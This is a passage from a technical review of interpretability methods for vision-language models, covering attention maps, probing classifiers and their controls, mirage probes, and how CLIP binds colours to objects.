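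These results are compatible, because a model can attend to the right part of an image and still misread it. The drop in accuracy is evidence that attention identifies important patches only if it is larger than the drop from masking the same number of random patches.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found a similar result in a text-only language model instructed not to use a certain word. When the model would very likely have used the word without the instruction, its attention to the forbidden word was 0.012 when it complied and 0.011 when it failed. Its attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The attention patterns therefore gave almost no indication of whether the model would follow the instruction.

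*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applied three tests to heatmaps from medical vision-language models:

- **Overlap with the finding:** The heatmap should overlap more with the box around a finding in a chest X-ray than with shifted, distant or randomly sized boxes. Without these controls, a map that always highlighted the middle of the chest could seem accurate.
- **Agreement with radiologists:** The heatmap should match outlines that radiologists drew.
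- **Effect on the output:** Covering highlighted patches should affect the output. The study covered patches in a 16 × 16 grid, which took 256 runs per case.

Every vision-language model failed at least one of the three tests, but image classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed them all.

Researchers can also intervene on attention directly. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses attention knockouts on Qwen3-VL-4B, which block attention between chosen tokens and rescale the remaining weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, blocking the first changes the others to 0.6 and 0.4. If the answer then changes, the model probably relied on the blocked connection. If the answer stays the same, the information may have been unnecessary or may have arrived by another route.

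*Where To Look?* (2026) proposes measuring each image token's causal effect on the output and correlating it with how much the token's patch overlaps the box around the target object. A high correlation would indicate that the model relies on the expected part of the image.

However, the model may still use the object when the correlation is low. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined how models determine which of two coloured squares is on the left. Replacing only the squares' image tokens with tokens from another picture did not reliably change the answer, but replacing the surrounding background tokens as well did. The background tokens contained information about the order of the squares, so a map that highlighted only the squares would look sensible but miss part of what the answer depended on.

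## Training probes on internal states

A probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen model's hidden states. Because the researcher chooses which states to test, a probe can find information in places that an attention map does not highlight, such as background tokens.

Many papers use the word "probing" more loosely. Hendricks and Nematzadeh put it in the title of a study that tests match scores, and *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models* (2023), a survey, lists their verb test among "probing tasks" beside studies that train classifiers. Matching tests use an output the model already has, so from here on "probe" refers only to a trained classifier, which adds a new output.

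### The procedure

To probe a model for the verb in pictures like the trail photograph, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Freeze the model, so that training the probe can't change it.
2. Choose a layer and a token position, such as LXMERT's summary token or the average of all image tokens.
3. Run the model on labelled photographs of people walking and running, and save the hidden state $h$ for each.
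4. Train a classifier to predict the label from $h$.
5. Test it on photographs that were not in the training set.
6. Compare its accuracy with references, such as guessing or the same kind of probe on a text-only model.

The most common classifier is logistic regression:

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y=1$ stands for "running", and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to raise the probability of the correct labels. Take a hidden state with only two numbers, $h = (2, -1)$, and a probe with $w = (1.5, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the probe predicts "running". This probe is linear because it only multiplies the numbers by weights and adds them up. A more flexible probe adds its own layer between the hidden state and the prediction.

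*Are Vision-Language Transformers Learning Multimodal Representations?* (Salin, Farah and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of vision-language models using probes. The probes tested for visual, linguistic and multimodal properties before and after the models were fine-tuned on particular tasks. Farah's slides on the project, *Sondage des représentations Vision-Langage* (2021), describe linear probes with the text-only model BERT and the image models ResNet and ViT as references. The project also paired pictures with the wrong text. If a probe predicts an object's colour just as well from these mismatched pairs, the colour information must come from the text.

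Salin and colleagues found that the models used both image and text to understand colour but seemed to rely on text biases for objects' size and position. Further training on multimodal tasks did not necessarily help. Farah suspects that the object detector supplying the image regions limited UNITER and LXMERT.

The slides also conclude that the models rely much more on language than on vision, but probes alone can't establish that. If a probe can predict an object's position from the text alone, the hidden states carry textual information about position, but the model may still use the picture when it computes a match score.

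### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe is itself a trained model, so its accuracy depends on both what it can learn and what the hidden states contain. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) separates these two factors by giving the probe a second task with arbitrary labels.

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or one of 43 other categories. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 labels at random and keeps it in every sentence. "Dog" might always be 17 and "runs" always 4. No grammatical knowledge helps here. The probe has to recognise each word from its hidden state and memorise the label that goes with it. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

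$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes label parts of speech about equally well, but the probe with 1,000 units memorises random labels almost as well as it labels parts of speech. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual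 words are easier to recognise from the first.

A similar control for the verb probe could randomly assign "walking" or "running" to each setting, such as a trail, a beach or a kitchen, and give every photograph taken there that label. A probe that learned these labels easily could also learn from the real data to associate running tracks with running, without using any information about the action.

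*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best model for one is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike language. For example, the word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its control label never changes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that works by prompting the language model. It reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. Judged by selectivity, it would be the worst of the probes compared, although another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe, because hidden states contain information about which word they belong to, and the control task requires that information.

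### Counting bits instead of errors

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice knows the labels and wants to send them in as few bits as possible to Bob, who has only the hidden states. If both had the same trained probe, a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ would take $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, which is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.07 bits when $p$ is 0.95. But Bob doesn't start with the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

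One solution is to send the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without any probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on it, which they use to encode the second block. They retrain on both blocks, encode the third, and so on. For $n$ labels of $K$ kinds, with blocks ending at items $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

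where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ items.

Suppose eight photographs are each labelled "walking" or "running". The first two labels take 1 bit each to encode. A probe trained on those two examples gives each of the next two correct labels a probability of 0.8, so they take 0.64 bits in total. After retraining on all four, the probe gives each of the last four correct labels a probability of 0.95, so they take 0.30 bits in total. The full code is 2.94 bits long, compared with 8 bits without a probe. The code would be much longer if the probe needed thousands of examples to reach the same final accuracy.

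Voita and Titov applied this to the same model and tasks as Hewitt and Liang, using a probe with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Code length, real task | Code length, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

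In layer 1, the probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random labels differs by less than six points, but the random labels take more than five times as many bits to encode. In layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels, so its selectivity is negative, but the real labels still have the shorter code. Code length also stayed stable across ten probe designs, while accuracy did not, so researchers don't have to search for a probe of the right size.

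### Properties that go together

A probe can be selective and have a short code without having found the intended property. Suppose 90% of the runners in the training and test photographs wear sports clothes, but only 10% of the walkers do. A probe that detects only clothing will be right 90% of the time. It will also be selective, because random control labels have nothing to do with clothing, and it will have a short code, because the rule is simple. High selectivity rules out a probe that merely memorises, but not one that detects a correlated property, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far in treating it as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the target property.

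Some studies instead use shuffled labels as a reference, keeping the hidden states but reassigning the labels at random, item by item. No rule then connects states to labels, so even a very large probe should score at chance on new items. A higher score points to a fault, such as copies of the same picture in the training and test sets. But a chance score doesn't show that the probe is too small to memorise, because memorised labels don't help on new items. It also doesn't rule out that the probe relies on clothing, since shuffling breaks the link between label and clothing too.

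If researchers know which other feature the labels correlate with, they can shuffle the labels only among examples that share that feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another, so they detect more than position. Researchers could likewise shuffle the verb study's labels separately among people in sports clothes and people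 in other clothes.

With multimodal models, the correlate that a probe detects is often in the text. One task in Dahlgren Lindström's *Probing Multimodal Embeddings for Linguistic Properties* is to predict whether a caption is semantically congruent. If the altered captions sound odd, a probe can detect them from the text alone, as Vera could on ARO.

### Information the model does not need

A model may not use a property even when a probe correctly detects it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained others of the same kinds on equally large samples of ordinary data, then probed both groups for tense using sentences in the past and present.

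For one of the networks, the probe identified tense correctly 82.79% of the time after past-only training and 82.93% of the time after ordinary training, compared with 50% by chance. The results were just as close when the probe identified whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense dropped to between 60% and 64%, still above chance and still about the same for both kinds of training. Generative vision-language models also start from parts that are already trained, a language model and usually a vision encoder, so a property that a probe finds in them may be left over from either.

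In a simpler experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c", which had no bearing on the answer, at random into half of the strings. A probe still detected the "c" well above chance. The probe did worse when the network's hidden states were smaller, although the network's accuracy on its task barely changed. Spare capacity may therefore be one reason networks keep information they don't need.

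*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a related result for LLaVA-NeXT, a generative vision-language model. The researchers averaged the hidden states of all image tokens and trained linear probes to name the main object from 1,000 categories. Throughout the model, the probes did about as well as classifiers built on dedicated image networks. But when the researchers set the image tokens' states to zero after layer 12, the model's descriptions stayed about as coherent as before. The information had already moved to the text tokens, so a successful probe on later image tokens detects information that the model probably no longer needs there. Coherence is a rough measure, though, because a fluent description can name the wrong object.

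Rajaram and colleagues changed the hidden states to find out what the model uses. They took the average state for one category, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference to the image tokens. When they used this method to shift the hidden states for a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. This is evidence that the model uses the direction defined by that difference.

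### When a probe misses information

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one, because a model can't use information it doesn't have. That inference is safe only if the probe had a fair chance of finding the information, and there are several reasons a probe might miss information the model has.

Averaging can dilute local information. Suppose an image has 256 tokens and only four of them cover the runner's legs. Each of the four differs by an amount $d$ between running and walking, and every token also has independent random variation of size $s$. In the average over all tokens, the difference shrinks to $4d/256$ and the variation to $s/\sqrt{256}$. The ratio of signal to noise is

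$$\frac{4d/256}{s/16} = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{d}{s}$$

or a quarter of what a single relevant token offers. Averaging only the four relevant tokens would double the ratio, to $2d/s$. The loss matters less for the categories in Rajaram and colleagues' study, since the main object usually fills much of the picture. Averaging also discards which token held which feature, and for binding that may be the very thing the probe is looking for. A probe can avoid the problem by learning its own weights for the tokens, as an attention layer does, but such a probe has more capacity to learn the task by itself and needs stricter controls.

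The classifier may also be too simple. For example, one number in the hidden state might be +1 if the left square is red and −1 if it is blue, and another number might encode the right square's colour in the same way. The state then determines whether the squares have the same colour, but no straight line separates the "same" points, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), from the "different" points, (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). If all four cases are equally common, a linear probe can't exceed 75% accuracy, while a probe with a small hidden layer can reach 100%. Rajaram and colleagues mention the days of the week as an example of simple information that language models seem to encode nonlinearly.

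A probe can also have too little training data. A logistic probe on states of 2,000 numbers can almost always fit any labelling of 98 examples perfectly, so its training accuracy is not evidence that the states encode the label, and the rule it learns may not carry over to new items. One check is to train the probe on increasing amounts of data. If accuracy on new items is still rising at the largest amount, a low score is only weak evidence that the hidden states lack the information.

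### A probe that receives the answer

*Mirage* showed that models often describe and answer questions about images they have not received. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) asks whether models also answer without using images they have received, and whether their hidden states reveal this. For example, a model may correctly answer a question about a chest X-ray without using the X-ray. The answer alone can't show whether the model used the image, so the probe's labels have to come from another source.

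Ben-Levi and colleagues had each model answer every question with and without the image, and compared the replies. They labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word vectors). They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model replied that it was uncertain or couldn't answer because the image was missing. They left out ambiguous cases, in which the model answered confidently without the image but gave a different answer or a differently worded reply with it.

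These labels are a behavioural proxy, because a model whose reply counts as "mirage-like" may still have used the X-ray when it had one.

The choice of labels is another difficulty. Ben-Levi and colleagues tried counting the ambiguous replies as mirage-like, and defining the non-mirage class by questions that can't be answered correctly without the image. Both changes lowered the probes' accuracy substantially, so they kept the original scheme. But choosing labels because they are easier to predict makes the probes look better whether or not the labels are valid.

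To build the training data, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times without changing its meaning. If some versions of a question led to a mirage-like reply and others to a non-mirage-like one, they took one of each as a contrast pair. Both versions in a pair have the same image and nearly the same wording, so a probe can't predict the label from the topic. For Ovis2.5-2B, a small generative model, this produced 98 examples from VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images.

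The probes trained on these pairs and then classified other replies, half of them mirage-like:

| Probe | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the reply only | 61.9% | 59.1% |
| Logistic, one layer | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| With a hidden layer | 72.2% | 72.4% |
| Logistic, all layers together | 67.0% | 67.4% |
| Logistic, difference between states with and without the image | 97.4% | 96.0% |

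For Ovis, the probe trained on all layers together scores 8 points lower than the single-layer probe, even though its input includes everything the single-layer probe receives. The likely cause is the small training set, since each additional layer gives the probe more ways to fit 98 examples by chance.

The difference probe's 97.4% looks like the main result, but this probe has an input that the ordinary logistic probe lacks. It receives

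$$\Delta h = h^{\text{img}} - h^{\emptyset}$$

where $h^{\emptyset}$ is the hidden state from the run without the image. That run also determined the label. If $h^{\emptyset}$ is an average over the words of the reply without the image, as the method's description suggests, it contains the refusal that makes an example non-mirage-like.

Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 while the model is writing that it can't see an image, and 0 otherwise. With the image, it is 0 for both classes. Without the image, it is 0 for mirage-like examples and 1 for the others. Subtracting the second state from the first gives 0 for mirage-like examples and −1 for the others, which separates the classes perfectly even though the number with the image is the same for both. Similar wording in the replies with and without the image has the same effect, because nearly identical replies have nearly identical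 average states, so their difference is close to zero.

The 97.4% score therefore shows only that the two runs together reveal the label, which was true by construction. It is not evidence that the hidden states of a model given an X-ray encode whether the model is using the X-ray. A probe trained on $h^{\emptyset}$ alone would be a useful comparison. If it also scored about 97%, the states with the image would add almost nothing. The difference probe also has little practical use as a detector, since anyone who can run the model twice can compare the two replies directly.

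The logistic probe's 75.0% is better evidence because the probe uses only the run with the image. It is 13 points above the baseline that uses the words of the reply, but that baseline is a Naive Bayes classifier that uses only which words and word pairs occur. As with SugarCrepe, a stronger text-only model might detect cues that a weaker one misses, so a probe on a text-only language model's hidden states for the same replies would be a harder test. The samples are also small, and 75% on a single test of 100 replies has a margin of error of about 8.5 points. Finally, the published figure comes from the best-scoring of three ways of averaging the tokens, and picking the best tends to raise the score.

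Ben-Levi and colleagues state that the logistic probes trained on contrast pairs beat the text baseline for every model, benchmark and part of the network, but their tables contain an exception. On the medical benchmark MedXpertQA, a probe on one type of layer output in Ovis scored 63.3%, against 66.7% for the baseline, which uses only the words. Neither score is very reliable, because there were only 18 training examples.

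Probes also could not detect the mirage label in the vision encoder. For the contrast pairs, this was inevitable because the encoder processes the image before the question arrives. Both members of a pair have the same image, so the encoder's output is identical and no probe could tell them apart.

Probes separated the classes better on VQA-RAD than on the other benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the text and one in which it builds a false image internally. To support this, they measured how much the question text raises the log-probability that Ovis gives to the correct answer. The average was +1.20 on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the text seems to offer little help. They call the idea a hypothesis and their evidence correlational. A probe for the content of the supposed image,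 such as which side of the chest shows a shadow, would test the hypothesis more directly. Replacing the hidden states that encode that content would then show whether the answer depends on them.

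## Colours and objects in CLIP: where matching and probing disagree

A matching test and a probe can support opposite conclusions about the same vectors. The clearest case is how CLIP binds colours to objects. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) showed CLIP pictures of two coloured objects and tested whether it could pick the true caption, such as "orange square and blue triangle", over the same caption with the colours swapped. Its accuracy was close to chance. But linear probes given only the image vector, or only the caption vector, identified each object's colour almost without error.

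### Two tests on the same pictures

The study used three sets of computer-generated pictures. CLEVR has cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. PUG:SPAR shows two animals, but the one on the left is always blue or grass-textured and the one on the right is always red or stone-textured. A probe could use position as a shortcut, so Koishigarina and colleagues made a third set, PUG:SPARE, in which the colours don't depend on position.

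For each kind of object, they trained one probe on image vectors and another on caption vectors. A cube probe, for example, receives the vector of a scene that contains a cube and predicts which of eight colours the cube is. No combination of two coloured objects appears in both the training and the test data. If "brown cube and red cylinder" is in the test set, the training data pairs brown cubes with other objects but never with red cylinders. As an upper reference, they also trained CLIP's encoders themselves to predict the colours.

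| | CLEVR | PUG:SPAR | PUG:SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, true against swapped caption (chance 50%) | 56% | 51% | 50% |
| Probe on image vectors | 96% | 99% | 95% |
| Probe on caption vectors | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Image encoder trained on the task | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Guessing a colour at random | 12% | 25% | 12% |

CLIP's 56% on CLEVR is not clearly better than guessing. When Koishigarina and colleagues split the pictures for a later experiment, CLIP scored 49% on the training part and 58% on the test part.

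### What a probe can do without binding

Random guessing is too low a reference for the probes. Suppose a vector recorded only which colours and shapes are present, as an unordered list. For a red cube and a blue sphere, the cube probe could rule out six of the eight colours and then guess between red and blue. On CLEVR, both objects have the same colour in one of eight combinations, so this probe would be right

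$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{7}{8}\cdot\frac{1}{2} \approx 56\%$$

of the time. On PUG:SPARE, where the two colours always differ, it would be right 50% of the time. CLIP's image vectors are far above both figures.

As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues also reset CLIP's encoders to random weights and trained them to identify which colours a CLEVR scene contains, with no reward for linking colours to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% from images and 85% from captions. Both figures are above 56%, so the encoders must have kept some information about binding, which their training didn't penalise. The paper nevertheless treats the results as confirmation that vectors without binding can't support accurate probes.

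The control therefore measures how much binding information an encoder keeps when its training doesn't reward keeping it. For captions it keeps a great deal, because a text encoder processes the words in order and traces of that order can survive in its output. The 100% for CLIP's caption vectors is therefore weak evidence that CLIP's training taught it anything about binding. The 30-point gap for images is much stronger evidence.

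*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), a follow-up by the same three researchers, adds a comparison with untrained encoders. The probe succeeds if it ranks both objects in a scene above every coloured object that is absent. On encoders with random weights, it succeeded 71% of the time for images and 60% for text, compared with 96% and 100% on CLIP. CLIP's training made the information easier to extract, but some of it was already present in the untrained encoders.

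### Crowded scenes

As the number of objects in a CLEVR scene rose to as many as ten, the probes' accuracy on images fell from about 90% to about 60%, while their accuracy on captions stayed above 80%. Part of the fall comes from stricter scoring, because the cube probe has to get the colour of every cube in a scene right. A probe that got each cube's colour right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would succeed on only 73% of scenes with three cubes.

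A second experiment used a search task from psychology. Each picture contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contained one red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time in pictures with up to 35 objects. CLIP's own match scores stayed at chance, as did a classifier on an untrained CLIP. A vector that didn't bind colours to shapes could still solve this task by counting, since red objects outnumber cubes by one only when a red sphere is present. But CLIP seems unable to count 35 objects that exactly, so binding is the more likely explanation.

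All of this supports the weakest of the three claims about understanding, that CLIP's vectors encode which colour belongs to which object. The matching scores are evidence against the second claim, that CLIP uses this information when it compares a picture with a caption.

### How the comparison loses the information

Both results can be true because cosine similarity registers a difference only if the image vector and the caption vector express it along the same direction. Take vectors of three numbers. The first stands for the objects and colours present, the second for the pairing as the image encoder records it, and the third for the pairing as the text encoder records it:

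| | Vector |
|---|---|
| Picture of an orange square and a blue triangle | (3, 1, 0) |
| True caption | (3, 0, 1) |
| Swapped caption | (3, 0, −1) |

A probe on pictures can read the pairing from the second number in the picture's vector, and a probe on captions can read it from the third number in the caption's vector. But the picture's dot product with either caption is 9, and all three vectors have the same length, so both captions get the same match score.

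Koishigarina and colleagues found signs of such a mismatch by comparing the weights of the image probes with those of the caption probes. The cosine similarity of the weights should be high if both encoders recorded the pairing in the same way, but it was between 0.09 and 0.20.

CLIP's training does little to align the two directions, because the swapped version of a caption almost never appears in the same batch. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) finds that the objective's reward for binding almost disappears at the scale of web data. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proves, under idealised assumptions, that a text encoder that gives a caption and its swapped version the same vector can meet the training objective as well as one that gives them different vectors. The probes show that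 CLIP's actual text encoder does distinguish the two captions, so the theorem explains only why training need not produce a match score that distinguishes them.

Negation shows a similar pattern. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that CLIP ranks photographs almost identically for an object and its negation, such as "a dog" and "no dog" (a rank correlation of 0.94). For "no dog", a photograph without a dog outscored one with a dog only about 12% of the time. The researchers then split each caption vector into the part explained by a plain mention of the object and a remainder. When they amplified the remainder, the figure rose to about 66%, so the caption vector had encoded the negation, but too weakly to affect the ranking. Amplification didn't work for "neither A nor B", because the remainder favoured pictures containing both objects.

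### Adding a linear map

If the two encoders record the pairing along different directions, a rotation of one set of vectors might repair the match score. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this by multiplying each caption vector $v$ by a matrix $A$ before comparing it with the image vector $u$:

$$s(u,v) = u^{\top} A\, v$$

In the example above, a matrix that swaps the second and third numbers turns the captions into (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0). The dot products become 10 and 8, so the true caption scores higher.

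They trained $A$ with a contrastive loss like CLIP's, adding swapped captions as extra wrong answers, and kept CLIP's weights fixed. The matrix has about 590,000 parameters, compared with 428 million in CLIP. On new two-object combinations, matching accuracy rose to 95% on CLEVR, 97% on PUG:SPAR and 94% on PUG:SPARE. The similarity between the image probes and the caption probes also rose, to between 0.65 and 0.78.

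For ordinary photographs, they trained the matrix on COCO captions with shuffled nouns and adjectives as the wrong answers. They also trained a version without the shuffled captions, which helps to explain where the gains come from:

| | CLIP | Map trained without shuffled captions | Map trained with shuffled captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 64% | 69% |
| ARO, relations | 63% | 59% | 82% |
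| ARO, scrambled COCO captions | 48% | 32% | 81% |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| SugarCrepe, additions | 73% | 83% | 81% |

Nearly all of the gain on ARO depends on the shuffled captions. This is a reason for caution, because a linear map can learn to spot foils by their wording, as text-only models do on ARO. The score contains the term $\bar u^{\top} A\, v$, where $\bar u$ is the average image vector. This term depends only on the caption, so training can turn it into a detector of odd wording. The SugarCrepe gains are somewhat better evidence, but that benchmark also has text-only shortcuts. CLEVR and the PUG sets pair colours with objects arbitrarily, so judging the wording doesn't help, and the improvement there must come from the images.

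The map also has a cost. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet's mostly single-object pictures fell from 56% to 46%.

### Whether the ability belongs to CLIP

One argument for crediting CLIP is that the map can't create information. If two scenes had the same image vector, no map applied to the caption vectors could make the scenes' scores differ. The map is also tiny compared with the encoders, and it works on vectors CLIP has already computed.

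However, the linear map is trained on examples that show which differences matter, and CLIP had no such examples. Mean-erasure, the correction for Winoground's image offsets, uses a fixed formula instead. The linear map is closer to a probe, and as with a probe, it is unclear how much of the result comes from what the map itself learned.

The information seems to come from CLIP's encoders, and the ability to match by it from CLIP and the map together. A low matching score is therefore good evidence of what CLIP will do in use, but not of what its vectors contain.

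### Colours and shapes that never appeared together

The results so far don't test the third claim, that CLIP generalises, because the training data for the probes and the map included every coloured object. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak et al., 2024) tested this claim by holding out whole colour–shape pairs. For instance, the training pictures included red spheres and blue cubes but no red cubes.

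The model has to pick the label that fits one of the objects in a picture. If the picture shows a yellow sphere and a red cube, the options might be "yellow sphere", "yellow cube", "red sphere" and two random labels. CLIP without further training chose correctly 27.0% of the time on the training pictures and 31.4% on the held-out pairs. Guessing among all five labels gives 20%, and guessing among the three that use the picture's colours and shapes gives 33%. With only one object in the picture, CLIP scored 92.4% on the held-out pairs, so its difficulty lies in matching each colour to the right shape.

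Koishigarina and colleagues object that a label for one object poorly describes a scene with two, while "yellow cube" at least mentions something from each. Their own test avoids this problem by using complete captions, and CLIP still performed at chance.

After Lewis and colleagues trained CLIP on the task, it scored 86.9% on the training pictures but only 0.25% on the held-out pairs, which is far below chance. The design of the test helps to explain why. A training picture of a blue cube and a purple cylinder comes with the wrong answers "blue cylinder" and "purple cube", which are both held-out pairs, so the model sees these labels during training only as wrong answers. In the final test, the wrong answers can be labels that were right during training, such as "red cylinder" and "yellow cube" for a picture of a red cube and a yellow cylinder. The 0.25% score shows that the model had learned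 which labels tend to be right instead of a general way to pair colours with shapes, but it understates how much the model could tell from the picture.

The linear map did no better under these conditions, reaching 1.29% when trained on the data from Lewis and colleagues. Koishigarina and colleagues reply that holding out whole pairs leaves too little variety in the training data to learn from, and that they meant to test binding separately from generalisation. That is a fair defence of the probes as evidence of encoding, but the third claim still has no support.

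### An argument that binding is impossible

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no model of CLIP's type can recognise objects properly and also bind attributes to them. Their proof has three steps:

1. A picture of two objects should be close to the vector of each object and far from all others. They conclude that its vector must be the sum of the two objects' vectors, rescaled to length 1.
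2. A red cube should stay close to other cubes while moving towards the word "red". They write its vector as the cube's vector plus a multiple of the vector for "red", and assume that this multiple is the same for every object that is not typically red or typically another colour.
3. Adding up the parts for a red cube and a blue sphere gives cube + sphere + red + blue, each with its own weight. A blue cube and a red sphere give exactly the same sum.

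If this described the real CLIP, the image probes could not exceed 56% on CLEVR, yet they reach 96%. Some assumption must therefore fail, and the second step is the likeliest place. Suppose a red cube's vector also has a term of its own, $e_{\text{red cube}}$, which is neither "red" nor "cube". The two scenes then differ by

$$e_{\text{red cube}} + e_{\text{blue sphere}} - e_{\text{blue cube}} - e_{\text{red sphere}}$$

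which is generally not zero. Kang and colleagues show that random noise would not rescue binding, but a term that recurs with every red cube isn't random noise. The first step is also stronger than it needs to be. Recognising objects requires only that the right ones score higher than the wrong ones, and many vectors besides the exact sum achieve that.

Kang and colleagues also state that re-projecting CLIP's vectors can't help, but the linear map re-projects them and raised CLEVR matching to 95%. Their own method computes the similarity between every word and every image patch instead of relying on a single vector, and a small network learns to score the resulting grid. On a CLEVR binding test where chance is 25%, this raised accuracy from 20.2% to 39.9%.

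*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* argues that any such impossibility result must be conditional, and gives a weaker limit. If a caption and its swapped version both lie within $\delta$ of a vector that is neutral about the pairing, a model can separate them by a margin of at most $2\sqrt{2\delta}$, which is 0.28 for $\delta = 0.01$. Keeping similar sentences close together therefore limits binding but does not rule it out.

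### Scenes as sums of objects

To measure how CLIP's vectors are built, Uselis and colleagues estimated a vector for each coloured object, such as a red cube, by averaging the vectors of all scenes that contain one. They then added the vectors of two objects and compared the sum with the real vector of the scene containing both. On CLEVR, these sums explained 78% of the variance between image vectors, and 83% when the estimates also accounted for each object's position in the scene description. For captions, the figures were 90% and 92%.

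The first step of the impossibility argument is thus roughly right about CLIP, but the second is not. Sums of separate colour and object vectors explained up to 71% of the variance in PUG:SPARE images, while sums of vectors for whole coloured objects explained up to 84%. The difference corresponds to the $e$ terms, and its small size is consistent with match scores that mostly reflect which colours and objects are present.

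To test whether the probes rely on these parts, Uselis and colleagues subtracted them from the image vectors and trained new probes on what was left:

| Subtracted from the image vector | Probe for single colours and object types | Probe for coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% | 96% |
| Colour and object-type vectors | 5% | 85% |
| Coloured-object vectors | 2% | 1% |
| Vectors of the wrong coloured objects | 86% | 92% |

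The third row shows that the probes depend on the coloured-object vectors, and the last row shows that subtracting arbitrary vectors of this kind does not have the same effect. Subtracting one object's vector and adding another's also gave a vector whose nearest neighbour was the intended new scene in almost every CLEVR case. These results are good evidence about how CLIP encodes binding, but they don't show that CLIP's match score uses that encoding.

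The additive structure also explains which scenes the linear map works on. CLEVR has only 24 coloured objects and PUG:SPARE has 96, while CLIP's vectors have 768 dimensions, so a matrix of that size can learn the correspondence between image and caption separately for each object. Because scenes are roughly sums of objects, the map also works on new combinations of familiar objects, but it may not work on unfamiliar objects.

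### A rule for new objects

For binding to generalise, CLIP would need a rule that produces the vector for a red cube from "red" and "cube". Uselis and colleagues call the mapping from a scene's contents to its vector the binding function, and they tested whether a simpler network could learn it. The network received the colour and type of each object and predicted CLIP's vector. They trained it on scenes made from 10% to 90% of the possible combinations of colour and type, then tested it on scenes made only from the remaining combinations.

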